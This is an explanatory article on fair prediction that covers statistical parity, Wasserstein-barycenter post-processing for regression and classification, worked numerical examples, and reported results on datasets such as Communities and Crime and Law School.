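# Pre-processing and post-processing for fair prediction: repairing the training data or adjusting the trained model

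## The prediction problem, statistical parity and the places to intervene

Machine-learning models predict salaries, loan repayments and exam grades from records of past cases, and their predictions often differ systematically between groups such as men and women. Researchers in fair prediction try to limit those differences while keeping the predictions useful. Two of their main strategies leave the learning algorithm unchanged. Pre-processing changes the training data, and post-processing changes the outputs of a trained model.

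*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an employer who wants to predict the market salary of each job applicant. The features X are the model's inputs, such as the applicant's education, experience and skills. The outcome Y is the salary. The sensitive attribute Z is the group membership that predictions should not depend on, here the applicant's sex. If the market has paid women less than men with the same skills, a model that predicts market salaries accurately will reproduce the gap.

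General-purpose language models can show such gaps too. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four models for salary targets for candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four recommended more for men, by $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found male versions of 2,484 matched résumés ahead by 0.98% to 2.82%, although part of that gap came from gender-coded adjectives they had added to the résumés. But the gap depends on the task. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports that when four models invented typical workers for a range of occupations, the median pay gap was zero, whereas official US figures show a gap of about $7,000 in men's favour.

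### Statistical parity

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in every group. Write f(X,Z) for the model's prediction. For every salary level t and any two groups z and z′, parity demands

P(f(X,Z) ≤ t | Z = z) = P(f(X,Z) ≤ t | Z = z′).

Under statistical parity, the share of women with a predicted salary of at most $50,000 must equal the share of men, and the same must hold at every other salary level. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means both groups receive "yes" at the same rate. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) note in *Fairness Through Awareness* that parity also means a person's prediction gives no information about which group the person belongs to.

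Statistical parity requires a model's predictions to have the same distribution in each group, not just the same average. Suppose a model predicts salaries of $20,000 and $80,000 for the two members of one group, and $40,000 and $60,000 for the two members of another. Both groups average $50,000, but their distributions differ. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance measures this difference as the largest gap, over all levels t, between the two groups' shares of predictions at or below t. Parity holds when the distance is 0. Here it is 0.5, because at t = $60,000 the share is 1 for the second group and 0.5 for the first, and no other level gives a larger gap.

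The definition of statistical parity does not include the outcome Y. A model that predicts the same salary for everybody satisfies parity but is useless, so researchers look for the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity.

Statistical parity is one contested definition of fairness among several. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes others, which require equal error rates or equally reliable predictions across groups. These definitions generally conflict when the groups' outcomes differ. Most of the results on repaired data and adjusted predictions concern statistical parity.

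### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not suffice

The simplest remedy is to delete Z from the records and train on X alone. Two people with identical features then receive identical predictions. But if the features are distributed differently among women and men, the predictions usually will be too. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) call features that correlate with a protected attribute "proxies", and note that several harmless-looking features can together reveal it. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), a model predicted applicants' gender from other fields, chiefly age and marital status, with an ROC-AUC of up to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

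Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested the effect of deletion by training a decision tree on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. When the inputs included sex, the rate of positive predictions was 16.48 percentage points higher for men than for women; without it, the gap was 16.65 points. On Dutch census data, the same step cut the gap from 34.91 to 17.92 points. Deletion can therefore reduce the gap substantially, but it isn't guaranteed to. Deletion would suffice if X were independent of Z, and much of pre-processing consists of constructing features that are.

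### The conditional expectation and squared loss

No model can predict every salary exactly, because people with the same features earn different amounts. The conditional expectation E(Y|X,Z) is the average outcome Y among people who share the same features X and belong to the same group Z, while E(Y|X) is the average among everyone with those features, regardless of group. If women with a certain set of qualifications earn $50,000, $60,000 or $70,000 in equal proportions, the conditional expectation of their salary is $60,000.

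This average is the best possible prediction under squared loss, the squared difference between prediction and outcome. To see why, write m for E(Y|X,Z) and split the error of any predictor f into two parts:

Y − f = (Y − m) + (m − f).

Squaring and averaging gives the average of each part squared, plus a cross term, twice the average of (Y − m)(m − f). Among people with the same X and Z, m − f is a fixed number, while Y − m averages to zero because m is the average of Y. The cross term vanishes, which leaves

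E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + E[(m − f)²].

The first term on the right is the error that no choice of f can remove, because people with the same X and Z can have different outcomes. The second is the squared distance between f and the conditional expectation, which is zero only when the two agree. In the example, a prediction of 60 thousand dollars has a mean squared error of 66.7, in squared thousands of dollars. A prediction of 55 thousand raises the error by 5² = 25, to 91.7.

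Xu and Strohmer (2023), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, use this decomposition to simplify the search for a fair predictor. Since the unavoidable error is the same for every f, the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity is the one closest to E(Y|X,Z). Chzhen and colleagues take the same step. A practitioner can therefore estimate the conditional expectation without considering fairness, then look for the nearest fair predictions. The argument depends on squared loss, since other losses, such as absolute error, may not decompose this way.

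Yes-or-no outcomes fit the same frame. Let Y be 1 if a borrower repays and 0 if not. The average of Y is then the share of borrowers who repay. If 70 of every 100 borrowers with given features repay, both the average of Y among them and their probability of repaying are 0.7. In symbols, E(Y|X,Z) = P(Y = 1|X,Z). A classification method that estimates this probability therefore estimates a conditional expectation, whatever loss function it minimises in training. Xu and Strohmer give logistic regression and random forests as examples of methods without a squared-loss objective.

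To turn a probability score into a decision, a lender has to choose a cut-off above which to approve. Chzhen (2023), in *Demographic parity constraint for algorithmic fairness*, observes that parity of the scores is a stronger requirement than parity of the decisions, because it gives equal approval rates at every cut-off rather than only at the chosen one.

### Wasserstein distance and barycenter

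Finding the nearest fair predictions requires a measure of the distance between two distributions. The KS distance works poorly for this because it compares shares of people and ignores amounts of money. If a model predicts $50,000 for every man and $49,999 for every woman, the KS distance is 1, its maximum, even though the predictions differ by only one dollar.

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the values are. One group's values can be moved in many ways until they match another's, and the Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance moved. In the example just given, it is one dollar.

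For single numbers such as salaries, the plan with the smallest average squared distance matches values by rank, from lowest to highest. Xu and Strohmer illustrate this with the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Matching 1 with 2 and 4 with 3 moves each value by 1, so the average squared distance is 1 and the Wasserstein distance, its square root, is also 1. The crossed matching, 1 with 3 and 4 with 2, moves each value by 2, so the average squared distance is 4. In general, if a < b in one group and c < d in the other, crossing adds a positive amount, 2(b − a)(d − c), to the total squared distance. When groups differ in size, percentiles replace ranks, so the plan matches the salary at the 30th percentile among women with the salary at the 30th percentile among men. The transport map is the rule that moves each value of one distribution to its place in another with the smallest total squared distance.

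The Wasserstein barycenter is a kind of average for whole distributions. It is the distribution with the smallest weighted average squared Wasserstein distance to the groups' distributions, where each group's weight is its share of the population. In one dimension, taking the weighted average of the matched values gives the barycenter. For groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} with equal weights, 1 is matched with 2 and 4 with 3, so the barycenter is {1.5, 3.5}. If the first group made up a quarter of the population, the barycenter would be {1.75, 3.25}, which is closer to the second group.

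With equal weights, every value moves by 0.5, so the average squared change is 0.25. Other ways of reaching parity require a larger change. The average is 0.5 if the first group moves onto {2, 3} and the second stays where it is, and 1.25 if the prediction is 2.5 for everyone. If the four starting values are conditional expectations, the decomposition implies that these figures are increases in mean squared error, and 0.25 is the smallest increase that achieves parity. Chzhen and colleagues derive the optimal post-processing rule under squared loss, which moves each group's predictions to the barycenter in the same way.

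Ranks exist only for single numbers. Each person's features form a list, and such lists have no single order from lowest to highest, so repairing X itself requires a more general method for computing the transport maps.

### Objections to statistical parity

Dwork and colleagues stated the three standard objections to statistical parity. The first is that it can reduce utility. In their example, the most talented students of one group go into engineering and those of the other go into finance. An organisation that recruits from economics without knowing this picks the wrong members of the first group, even while it maintains parity. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out a related problem, that imposing parity on a perfect predictor makes it less accurate if the groups' true rates differ. The same survey describes parity as suitable where the recorded outcomes are untrustworthy,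 and in that case accuracy measured against those outcomes is a doubtful standard.

The second objection is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm satisfies parity by selecting unqualified members of a group and later cites their poor performance to justify discrimination. The third is subset targeting. Parity between men and women does not imply parity between, say, older women and older men, and a firm can exploit the difference.

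Xu and Strohmer answer that the first two objections concern utility, and that choosing the most accurate predictor among the fair ones mitigates both. Because the barycenter preserves ranks within each group, an admissions model built this way on test scores admits the same top percentage of every racial group instead of an arbitrary selection. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) makes a similar case for adjustments that preserve rank. The answer works well against carelessness but less well against malice, since a firm that wants to select badly can satisfy parity without optimising anything. It also assumes that the ranking within each group is right. If past salaries undervalued some women relative to other women, the fair predictions will keep that order. Subset targeting also remains possible unless the practitioner includes the relevant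 combinations, such as sex together with age, in Z.

### Three places to intervene

A practitioner can intervene when preparing the data, training the model, or using its outputs.

Pre-processing acts on the data. Reweighing, an early method that Kamiran and Calders describe, gives some records more influence in training than others. In their illustration, four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants got a job. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants got a job, so hired women would make up 30% of the records if sex and hiring were independent. They make up only 20%, so each receives a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. The same calculation gives 0.75 for hired men, 2 for rejected men and 0.67 for rejected women. After weighting, the hiring rate is 60% in both groups, and the contents of the records are unchanged. However, balanced outcomes do not make the features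 independent of Z, so a model trained on the weighted records can still produce unequal predictions. A fair representation (X~, Y~) goes further by transforming both the features and the outcomes so that models trained on them satisfy parity.

In-processing changes the training by adding the fairness requirement to the objective that the algorithm minimises, as a constraint or a penalty. Chzhen's early examples include a 2018 method by Agarwal and colleagues, which alternates between fitting a classifier and raising the penalty on whichever fairness constraints the classifier violates.

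Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs. *IFFair* (2025) cites an early example from Kamiran and colleagues, which uses decision trees. A decision tree sorts people into end points, called leaves, and gives everyone in a leaf the same label. Their method changes the labels of some leaves in a trained tree to reduce the disparity.

Ferrara summarises the usual view of the trade-offs. Pre-processing works with any model, but it can destroy legitimate predictive patterns and often lacks guarantees about the remaining accuracy. In-processing typically gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but it ties the method to a particular kind of model. Post-processing needs no retraining, but it can degrade the model's predictions. Under squared loss, however, post-processing has an exact optimum. Xu and Strohmer aim to give pre-processing a comparable theory. Their central claim is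 that one repaired data set can serve any model that estimates a conditional expectation, while the barycenter rule for post-processing applies only to models with an explicit squared-loss objective.

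## How post-processing makes a trained regression model fair

Under squared loss, the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity maps each group's distribution of conditional expectations to the Wasserstein barycenter of those distributions. Chzhen and colleagues proved this at almost the same time as Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, who proved it independently in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020). Both teams also showed that imposing parity raises the mean squared error by the weighted average of the squared Wasserstein distances between the groups' distributions and the barycenter.

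### The barycenter theorem

Write m(X,Z) for the conditional expectation E(Y|X,Z), p_z for the share of the population in group z, and μ_z for the distribution of m(X,Z) within that group. Write W for the Wasserstein distance. Suppose that each μ_z has a density, which rules out ties, where many people in a group have exactly the same prediction. The theorem then states that the smallest increase in mean squared error compatible with parity is

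min over ν of Σ p_z W²(μ_z, ν),

where the sum runs over the groups and ν ranges over all distributions of predictions. The barycenter, written ν* below, attains this minimum.

By the decomposition of squared error, a predictor f adds exactly E[(m − f)²] to the unavoidable error. Splitting this average by group gives

Σ p_z E[(m − f)² | Z = z].

If f satisfies parity, its predictions have the same distribution ν in every group. Within group z, pairing each person's value of m with their value of f is one way of matching μ_z with ν. The squared Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared difference that any matching can achieve, so the group's term is at least W²(μ_z, ν). The total is therefore at least Σ p_z W²(μ_z, ν). This sum is smallest when ν is the barycenter, and no fair predictor can add less error than that minimum.

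It remains to find a predictor that attains the bound. Because μ_z has a density, there is a transport map T_z from μ_z to ν*. Define

f*(x,z) = T_z(m(x,z)).

The predictions f* have the distribution ν* in every group, so parity holds. For each group z, T_z moves μ_z to ν* with the smallest possible average squared change, which is W²(μ_z, ν*). The added error therefore equals the lower bound, so f* is optimal.

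Le Gouic and colleagues point out that only the decomposition relies on squared loss. They also prove the result for any fairness requirement that depends only on the distribution of predictions in each group, such as a cap on how much the groups' average predictions may vary. The increase in error from requiring fairness is then the smallest weighted squared distance from the μ_z to a set of distributions that the requirement allows.

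Post-processing needs randomisation when predictions are tied. Suppose a model predicts $50,000 for everyone in one group, while half of an equally large second group gets $40,000 and the other half $60,000. The barycenter has half its predictions at $45,000 and half at $55,000. No rule based only on the prediction can split the first group, so Le Gouic and colleagues assign its members to the two values at random. This adds an error of 25, in squared thousands of dollars, compared with 50 for a rule of this kind without randomisation, which would have to predict $50,000 for everybody. But random assignment gives identical people different salaries, which an employer may find hard to defend.

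### The formula: find the rank, then average

For single numbers, the theorem leads to a formula that a practitioner can compute. Let F_z(y) be the share of group z whose conditional expectation is at most y, and let Q_z(u) be the value at percentile u in group z. Because the cheapest plan matches equal percentiles, the barycenter problem splits into a separate problem for each percentile. At percentile u, the number with the smallest weighted average squared distance to the groups' values is their weighted average, Σ p_z Q_z(u). The optimal fair prediction is

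f*(x,z) = Σ p_z′ Q_z′(F_z(m(x,z))),

where the sum runs over all groups z′. In words, the rule finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and averages the results by group size.

Suppose women make up 40% of job applicants. A woman at the 30th percentile among women has a predicted salary of $42,000, and a man at the 30th percentile among men has one of $50,000. Both receive an adjusted prediction of 0.4 × 42,000 + 0.6 × 50,000 = $46,800. Chzhen and colleagues use such pairs to calculate what parity would cost an employer. This pair's total rises from $92,000 to $93,600 because women are half of the pair but only 40% of the applicants. Among 100 applicants at the 30th percentile of their own group, 40 women gain $4,800 each and 60 men lose $3,200 each, so the total doesn't change. The smaller group's predictions always change more, and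 the average prediction over the whole population stays the same.

### A worked example with two normal distributions

In a simple example, groups A and B are the same size and there is a single feature, X. X is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in group A and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in group B. The conditional expectation of the outcome is X in group A and X + 1 in group B. The unadjusted predictions are therefore also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in group A and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in group B. The KS distance between these two prediction distributions is about 0.71.

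A person who is c standard deviations above the group's mean has a prediction of c in group A and 3 + 2c in group B. The average of the two is 1.5 + 1.5c, so the barycenter is normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5. Writing y for the original prediction, the transport maps are

- group A: 1.5 + 1.5y;
- group B: 1.5 + 0.75(y − 3).

Someone one standard deviation above the mean has a prediction of 1 in group A or 5 in group B. Both maps give 3.

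In group A, the prediction changes by 1.5 + 0.5y. Since y has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared change is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5. In group B, the prediction changes by −1.5 − 0.25(y − 3). Since y − 3 has mean 0 and variance 4, the average squared change is 2.25 + 0.0625 × 4, which is also 2.5. Parity therefore raises the mean squared error by 2.5. Other adjustments either raise the error more or fall short of parity.

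| Adjustment | Added squared error | Remaining KS distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 |
| Shift both groups to mean 1.5, keep their spreads | 2.25 | 0.16 |
| Move both groups to the barycenter | 2.5 | 0 |
| Predict 1.5 for everyone | 4.75 | 0 |
| Move one group onto the other | 5 | 0 |

Most of the mean squared change in predictions here comes from the difference in means, and equalising the spreads adds only 0.25. With two groups, the minimum mean squared change is always p_A p_B W²(μ_A, μ_B), which here is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. If group A made up a tenth of the population, the minimum would fall to 0.9, even though the prediction for each member of that group would change more. Both maps are straight lines because both distributions are normal. Distributions with different shapes generally need curved maps.

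### From the formula to an algorithm

In practice nobody knows the conditional expectation or the groups' exact distributions. Chzhen and colleagues replace the conditional expectation with the output of a trained model, which they call the base estimator, and the distributions with samples of its predictions. The samples need only features and group membership. Outcomes are unnecessary, so an employer could use past applicants whose market salary it never learned. The algorithm has five steps:

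1. For each group, split the unlabelled records into two halves, one for finding ranks and one for looking up values.
2. Run the model on every record and add a tiny random number to each prediction. This is the jitter, and it can be as small as 0.00001.
3. Sort each half from lowest to highest.
4. For a new person, compute the model's prediction, add jitter, and find its position in the ranking half of that person's group.
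5. Take the value at the same relative position in every group's lookup half, and average these values by group size.

Suppose the ranking half for women contains predictions of 31, 38, 44 and 57 thousand dollars, and the model predicts 40 for a new woman. Her prediction is higher than two of the four, so her rank is 50%. If the women's lookup half contains 30, 39, 46 and 58, and the men's contains 35, 42, 47, 55, 61 and 70, the values at that rank are 39 for women and 47 for men. If the groups are the same size, her adjusted prediction is the average of these two values, $43,000.

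Jitter matters for models that produce many tied predictions, such as decision trees, because it breaks the ties at random. This provides the randomisation used in the theorem. Splitting the records keeps the ranks independent of the lookup values, which simplifies the proof that the outputs satisfy parity.

Le Gouic and colleagues also propose an algorithm, but its main version adjusts predictions for a fixed batch of people whose features are available in advance. They prove that the distribution of its outputs converges to the barycenter as the data grow, but they don't give a rate. The sorted-list method of Chzhen and colleagues works for any new applicant and has bounds for samples of a given size.

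### Parity for any base model

The parity guarantee holds for every base model and every population. Suppose the ranking half for women contains 100 records, and a new woman comes from the same population. If there are no ties, she is equally likely to occupy any of the 101 possible positions, whether the model predicts well or badly. Likewise, a new man is equally likely to occupy any position in the men's list. Since men and women with the same rank receive the same adjusted prediction, the two groups' predictions have nearly the same distribution.

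Chzhen and colleagues give two bounds in terms of N, the number of unlabelled records in the smaller of two groups. Averaged over all the samples the algorithm might have received, the groups' cumulative shares differ by at most 2/(N + 2) at any point, and they do not differ when both groups have equally many records. But an employer uses only one sample, which may favour one group by chance. For a single sample, the expected KS distance, which is the largest gap between the groups' cumulative shares, is at most 6/√(N + 1).

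The second bound is much weaker. It is about 0.60 with 100 records in the smaller group, which is almost no guarantee, and 0.06 with 10,000. These are worst-case limits, so actual disparities may be smaller. Still, a practitioner with a small minority group should measure the remaining disparity instead of relying on the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the unlabelled records to come from the same population as the people who later receive predictions. If the pool of applicants changes, the old lists no longer give correct ranks.

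### Accuracy only for a good base model

A model that outputs random numbers passes the parity guarantee. Accuracy needs a separate result, and that result depends on the quality of the base model. Chzhen and colleagues bound the expected absolute difference between the algorithm's output and the optimal fair prediction. The bound is a constant times the largest of three quantities:

- the base model's error in estimating the conditional expectation;
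- the error from estimating the groups' distributions, which shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled records per group;
- the error from estimating the groups' shares of the population.

When unlabelled records are plentiful, as they often are, most of the error comes from the base model. A practitioner who wants accurate fair predictions should therefore use the labelled data to train the best ordinary model available.

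The proof assumes that the density of each μ_z lies between two positive constants wherever predictions occur. The lower limit excludes the normal distributions in the worked example, because their density approaches zero in the tails. Chzhen and colleagues call this limit "rather strong" and suspect that a better proof could remove it, because their method performed well in experiments that may have violated it. They consider the upper limit necessary.

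Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, asks whether another fair method could learn faster than post-processing from the same data. He compares methods by their worst-case error over a class of possible populations, where error means the squared distance from the optimal fair predictor. The best achievable error for fair regression is at least that of ordinary regression, and at most a constant times the sum of that error and the error in estimating the transport maps. When the maps are the easier part to estimate, post-processing an optimal ordinary method is therefore optimal for fair regression, up to a constant. Earlier results assumed particular models, such as linear ones with normally distributed features. Fukuchi's result covers many classes of models, including some neural networks, but it requires that the transport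 maps never stretch or compress predictions by more than a fixed factor. It also assumes no prior knowledge of how the groups differ, and a practitioner who had such knowledge might do better.

### What happened on real data

Chzhen and colleagues tested the algorithm on five data sets. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict the rate of violent crime, with groups defined by the share of black residents. Law School, which has 20,649 students, and NLSY, a US survey of young people, both use a grade average as the outcome and race as the sensitive attribute. In the other two data sets, the sensitive attribute is gender. Student Performance contains the final grades of 649 pupils at two Portuguese schools, and a confidential university data set contains the first-semester grades of 5,000 students.

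Each test ran on 30 random splits of the data, with 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing. The base models included regularised least squares, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and random forests of 1,000 decision trees. The table gives average results before and after post-processing. The mean squared errors are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

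| Data set | Least squares: MSE | Least squares: KS | Random forest: MSE | Random forest: KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | .033 → .041 | .55 → .12 | .020 → .033 | .45 → .08 |
| Law School | .107 → .141 | .15 → .02 | .046 → .064 | .11 → .02 |
| NLSY | .153 → .203 | .73 → .09 | .055 → .070 | .55 → .03 |
| Student Performance | 4.77 → 5.62 | .50 → .04 | 3.59 → 4.18 | .45 → .02 |
| University | 2.24 → 2.98 | .14 → .02 | 1.31 → 1.49 | .10 → .01 |

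The KS distance fell by at least 78% in every case, while the error rose by 14% to 65%. On NLSY with least squares, the error rose by about a third and the KS distance dropped from .73 to .09. Even on the Law School data, where the initial disparity was small (a KS distance of .15), the error of least squares rose by 32%. One possible explanation is that the theoretical minimum depends on how far predictions must move, which the KS distance does not measure. Another is that the theorem concerns the true conditional expectation, which a linear model may estimate poorly.

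The comparison with in-processing methods is mixed. On NLSY with least squares, an in-processing method by Oneto and colleagues reached an MSE of .156 and a KS distance of .50, while post-processing had about 30% more error and 82% less disparity. With kernel regression, a non-linear form of least squares, the in-processing method cut the KS distance from .58 to .06 and raised the error only from .061 to .066. Post-processing reached a KS distance of .03 with an error of .081. The in-processing method was clearly preferable in this case for a practitioner who can tolerate a KS distance of .06. This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which compares predictors at exact parity and assumes a perfect base model.

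The smallest KS distances in the table should also be read with caution. Each test set for Student Performance has about 195 pupils. In samples of that size, two groups with identical distributions would show a KS distance of roughly 0.12 by chance alone, well above the reported values of 0.02 and 0.04. On the university data, chance alone would produce about 0.045, and the reported values are again lower, including those for some of the rival methods. The large reductions on the other data sets are more informative than these near-zero values.

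### Variants of the rule

*Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same structure but also protects the privacy of the people in the unlabelled sample. The algorithm sorts predictions into bins, adds random noise to the share of predictions in each bin, and computes the barycenter and transport maps from the noisy shares. The later steps use no personal records, so they cannot weaken the privacy protection. Fewer bins give better parity but larger errors, because everyone in a bin starts from the same rounded prediction. The paper also extends the theorem to approximate parity.

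Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, apply the rank formula within levels of a third variable. In their example, a model predicts students' grades and the third variable is ability. The rule ranks a student among students of the same gender and ability, then averages the groups' predictions at that rank. They show that, under their causal model, this satisfies counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a student's gender while holding ability fixed would not change the distribution of predictions. Since ability is continuous, the algorithm divides it into intervals. Narrower intervals group students who are more alike but contain fewer records. With the best interval width, both the remaining unfairness and the excess error shrink at a rate of about n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records. The approach assumes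 that ability has the same distribution in both groups and that a known function recovers it from the features. If that function underestimates women's ability, the rule will compare them with men of lower ability.

The formula requires each person's group membership at prediction time. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, avoid this by predicting membership with a model. Zuo, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD*, avoid it by editing the weights of a trained neural network so that the two groups have similar means and covariances after a chosen layer. Equal means and covariances ensure parity when the inputs to that layer are normally distributed, but not in general. Zuo and colleagues also argue that post-processing can achieve less when it adjusts only the outputs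 and leaves the model unchanged. Under squared loss, the barycenter theorem contradicts this when the model estimates the conditional expectation well and the user knows each person's group. The criticism is stronger when either condition fails. The Python package *EquiPy* (2025) implements the optimal-transport approach for data with several sensitive attributes.

### Several outputs at once

Some models predict several things about a person. For example, a college might predict how likely an applicant is to accept an offer and how likely they are to complete the degree. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows, with an example of this kind, that applying the rank formula to each output separately can leave the groups very different.

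In a simplified version, every score is either high or low. Half the applicants in group A score high on both outputs, and the other half score low on both. In group B, half score high only on acceptance and the other half only on completion. Each output on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so the rank formula changes nothing. Yet a college that requires two high scores admits half of group A and nobody from group B. Parity for several outputs therefore requires their joint distribution to be the same in both groups.

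The barycenter theorem still holds for predictions with several outputs, because its proof uses matchings and transport maps and not the order of the predictions. Only the rank formula depends on order. Xu and Strohmer derived the optimal fair predictor for outcomes with several components, and Li and colleagues give a corresponding theorem for post-processing any multi-output model. In the college example, with low coded as 0 and high as 1, one optimal matching pairs (0,0) with (0,1) and (1,1) with (1,0). Moving each pair to its midpoint gives predictions of (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5) in both groups. This adds 0.25 to the squared error summed over the two outputs, compared with 0.5 if everyone received (0.5, 0.5), but the completion score no longer distinguishes between applicants. Matching (0,0) with (1,0) instead would add the same error and make the acceptance score identical for everyone.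 When matchings tie like this, the optimal fair predictor need not be unique.

Computing the barycenter is much harder than sorting. One optimal matching is enough to construct it for two groups, but finding it exactly for many groups is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Li and colleagues use an approximation that computes the transport between each pair of groups and sends every prediction to the weighted average of its destinations. The weighted squared distance to the resulting distribution is at most twice the minimum. For people outside the sample, the algorithm averages the adjusted predictions of sample members with similar original predictions.

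This last step loses the strong parity guarantee of the single-output case, because that guarantee relied on ranks, which lists of numbers don't have. Li and colleagues instead prove a bound that depends on how well the sample represents each group's joint distribution. With more than four outputs, the sample size needed for a given precision grows rapidly with each additional output.

Li and colleagues applied the method to face images, chest X-rays and customer records, and compared it with six alternatives over five runs. At the same accuracy, it left less disparity than the alternatives in tasks with several yes-or-no labels. The contrast was clearest for image representations, which are lists of 128 or 512 numbers that a network computes from a picture for other models to use as inputs. Correcting each number separately left the demographic groups clearly distinguishable, while moving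 the whole list towards the barycenter largely removed the difference between them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that parity of the joint distribution is a strong requirement and may reduce accuracy more than an application warrants.

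## What post-processing requires of the loss, and how it handles classifiers

If Xu and Strohmer are right that the barycenter rule works only for models that explicitly minimise squared loss, post-processing cannot be used with many common classifiers. Their claim combines three questions that have different answers: whether the adjusted predictions satisfy parity, whether they are the most accurate fair predictions, and which loss the model minimised in training.

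### Parity, accuracy and training

Parity needs no particular loss, since the rank formula equalises the groups' distributions for any base model.

The barycenter theorem assumes that the user judges the final predictions by squared error. Under another measure of accuracy, different fair predictions may be optimal.

The training loss matters only indirectly, because any method that estimates E(Y|X,Z) well can be used, including logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy. If the estimates are accurate, moving them to the barycenter gives fair predictions with nearly the lowest possible squared error. Xu and Strohmer's claim is therefore too strong as a statement about training.

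### How the best fair prediction depends on the yardstick

Suppose three equally large groups have predictions of 10, 12 and 20 at the same rank, in thousands of dollars, and parity requires a single value for all three. The average squared distance from the three predictions is smallest at their mean, 14, where it is (16 + 4 + 36)/3 = 18.7, compared with 22.7 at 12. The average absolute distance is smallest at their median, 12, where it is 3.3, compared with 4 at 14. The median would stay at 12 even if the third group's prediction were 200.

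Both measures compare the fair prediction with the unadjusted one. An employer may care instead about the absolute error against actual salaries, which scatter around the predictions. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best shared value for this error is the median of all outcomes at that rank, with the groups pooled in proportion to their size. That median depends on how widely the outcomes scatter, and the table assumes that they scatter evenly on both sides of each prediction, up to the stated limit.

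| What the user minimises | Best shared prediction |
|---|---|
| Squared distance from the three predictions | 14 |
| Squared error against outcomes | 14 |
| Absolute distance from the three predictions | 12 |
| Absolute error against outcomes, scatter up to ±1 | 12 |
| Absolute error against outcomes, scatter up to ±5 | 13.5 |
| Absolute error against outcomes, scatter up to ±10 | 14 |

When there is little scatter, the pooled median is the middle group's prediction, but when there is a lot, the three groups' outcomes overlap and the median moves towards the mean.

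Feng and colleagues give a general rule. Let C(x,q) be the average loss from predicting q for people whose unadjusted prediction is x, and let Q_z(u) again be group z's prediction at percentile u. The best fair prediction at that percentile is the q that minimises

Σ p_z C(Q_z(u), q).

For squared loss this gives the weighted average of the groups' predictions, as before. For cross-entropy the sum is

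−Q̄ log q − (1 − Q̄) log(1 − q), where Q̄ = Σ p_z Q_z(u).

This is the cross-entropy for someone whose probability of "yes" is Q̄, and it is smallest at q = Q̄. The optimum is again the weighted average, so the barycenter rule can be optimal even when the loss isn't squared loss. Apart from terms that q cannot affect, the averages of both losses are linear in the conditional expectation, so averaging over groups has the same effect as averaging the conditional expectations.

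The same holds for the standard loss in Poisson regression, a method for predicting counts, but the rank formula must be applied to the expected counts, and a Poisson model usually outputs their logarithms. If two equal-sized groups have expected counts of 1 and 4 at some rank, the best fair prediction is 2.5, but applying the formula to the logarithms would give 2. The same mistake is possible in logistic regression. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 average to 0.7, but averaging the log-odds that the model computes internally gives a probability of 0.75.

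### Fair predictions for other losses

Some losses have no such formula. An employer might want to predict the salary that 75% of comparable applicants earn less than. The usual loss for this task is pinball loss, which here penalises a prediction that is too low three times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Feng and colleagues handle such cases in two steps:

1. Fit an ordinary model for each group and convert its predictions into ranks within the group.
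2. Fit one non-decreasing curve from rank to prediction for all groups together, choosing the curve with the smallest loss on the actual outcomes.

Any curve in the second step gives parity, because it gives the same prediction to equal ranks. The method works with many losses but uses recorded outcomes in both steps, whereas the sorted-list algorithm of Chzhen and colleagues needs none once the base model is trained.

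Feng and colleagues tested the method with pinball loss on the Communities and Crime data, with four groups defined by each community's predominant race. Over 100 random splits, it had a lower loss than a 2022 method by Liu and colleagues while keeping the KS distance low. Liu's method picks the fair predictions with the smallest squared distance from an ordinary quantile model's output, rather than those with the lowest pinball loss, which could explain its higher loss. Feng and colleagues also point out that their method estimates one curve, while Liu's needs a separate estimate for each group, which can be unstable in small groups. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences explains the result. In a second test, on 12,766 records from a US survey of health and retirement, they compared their method only with an unadjusted Poisson regression, which isn't designed to achieve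 parity.

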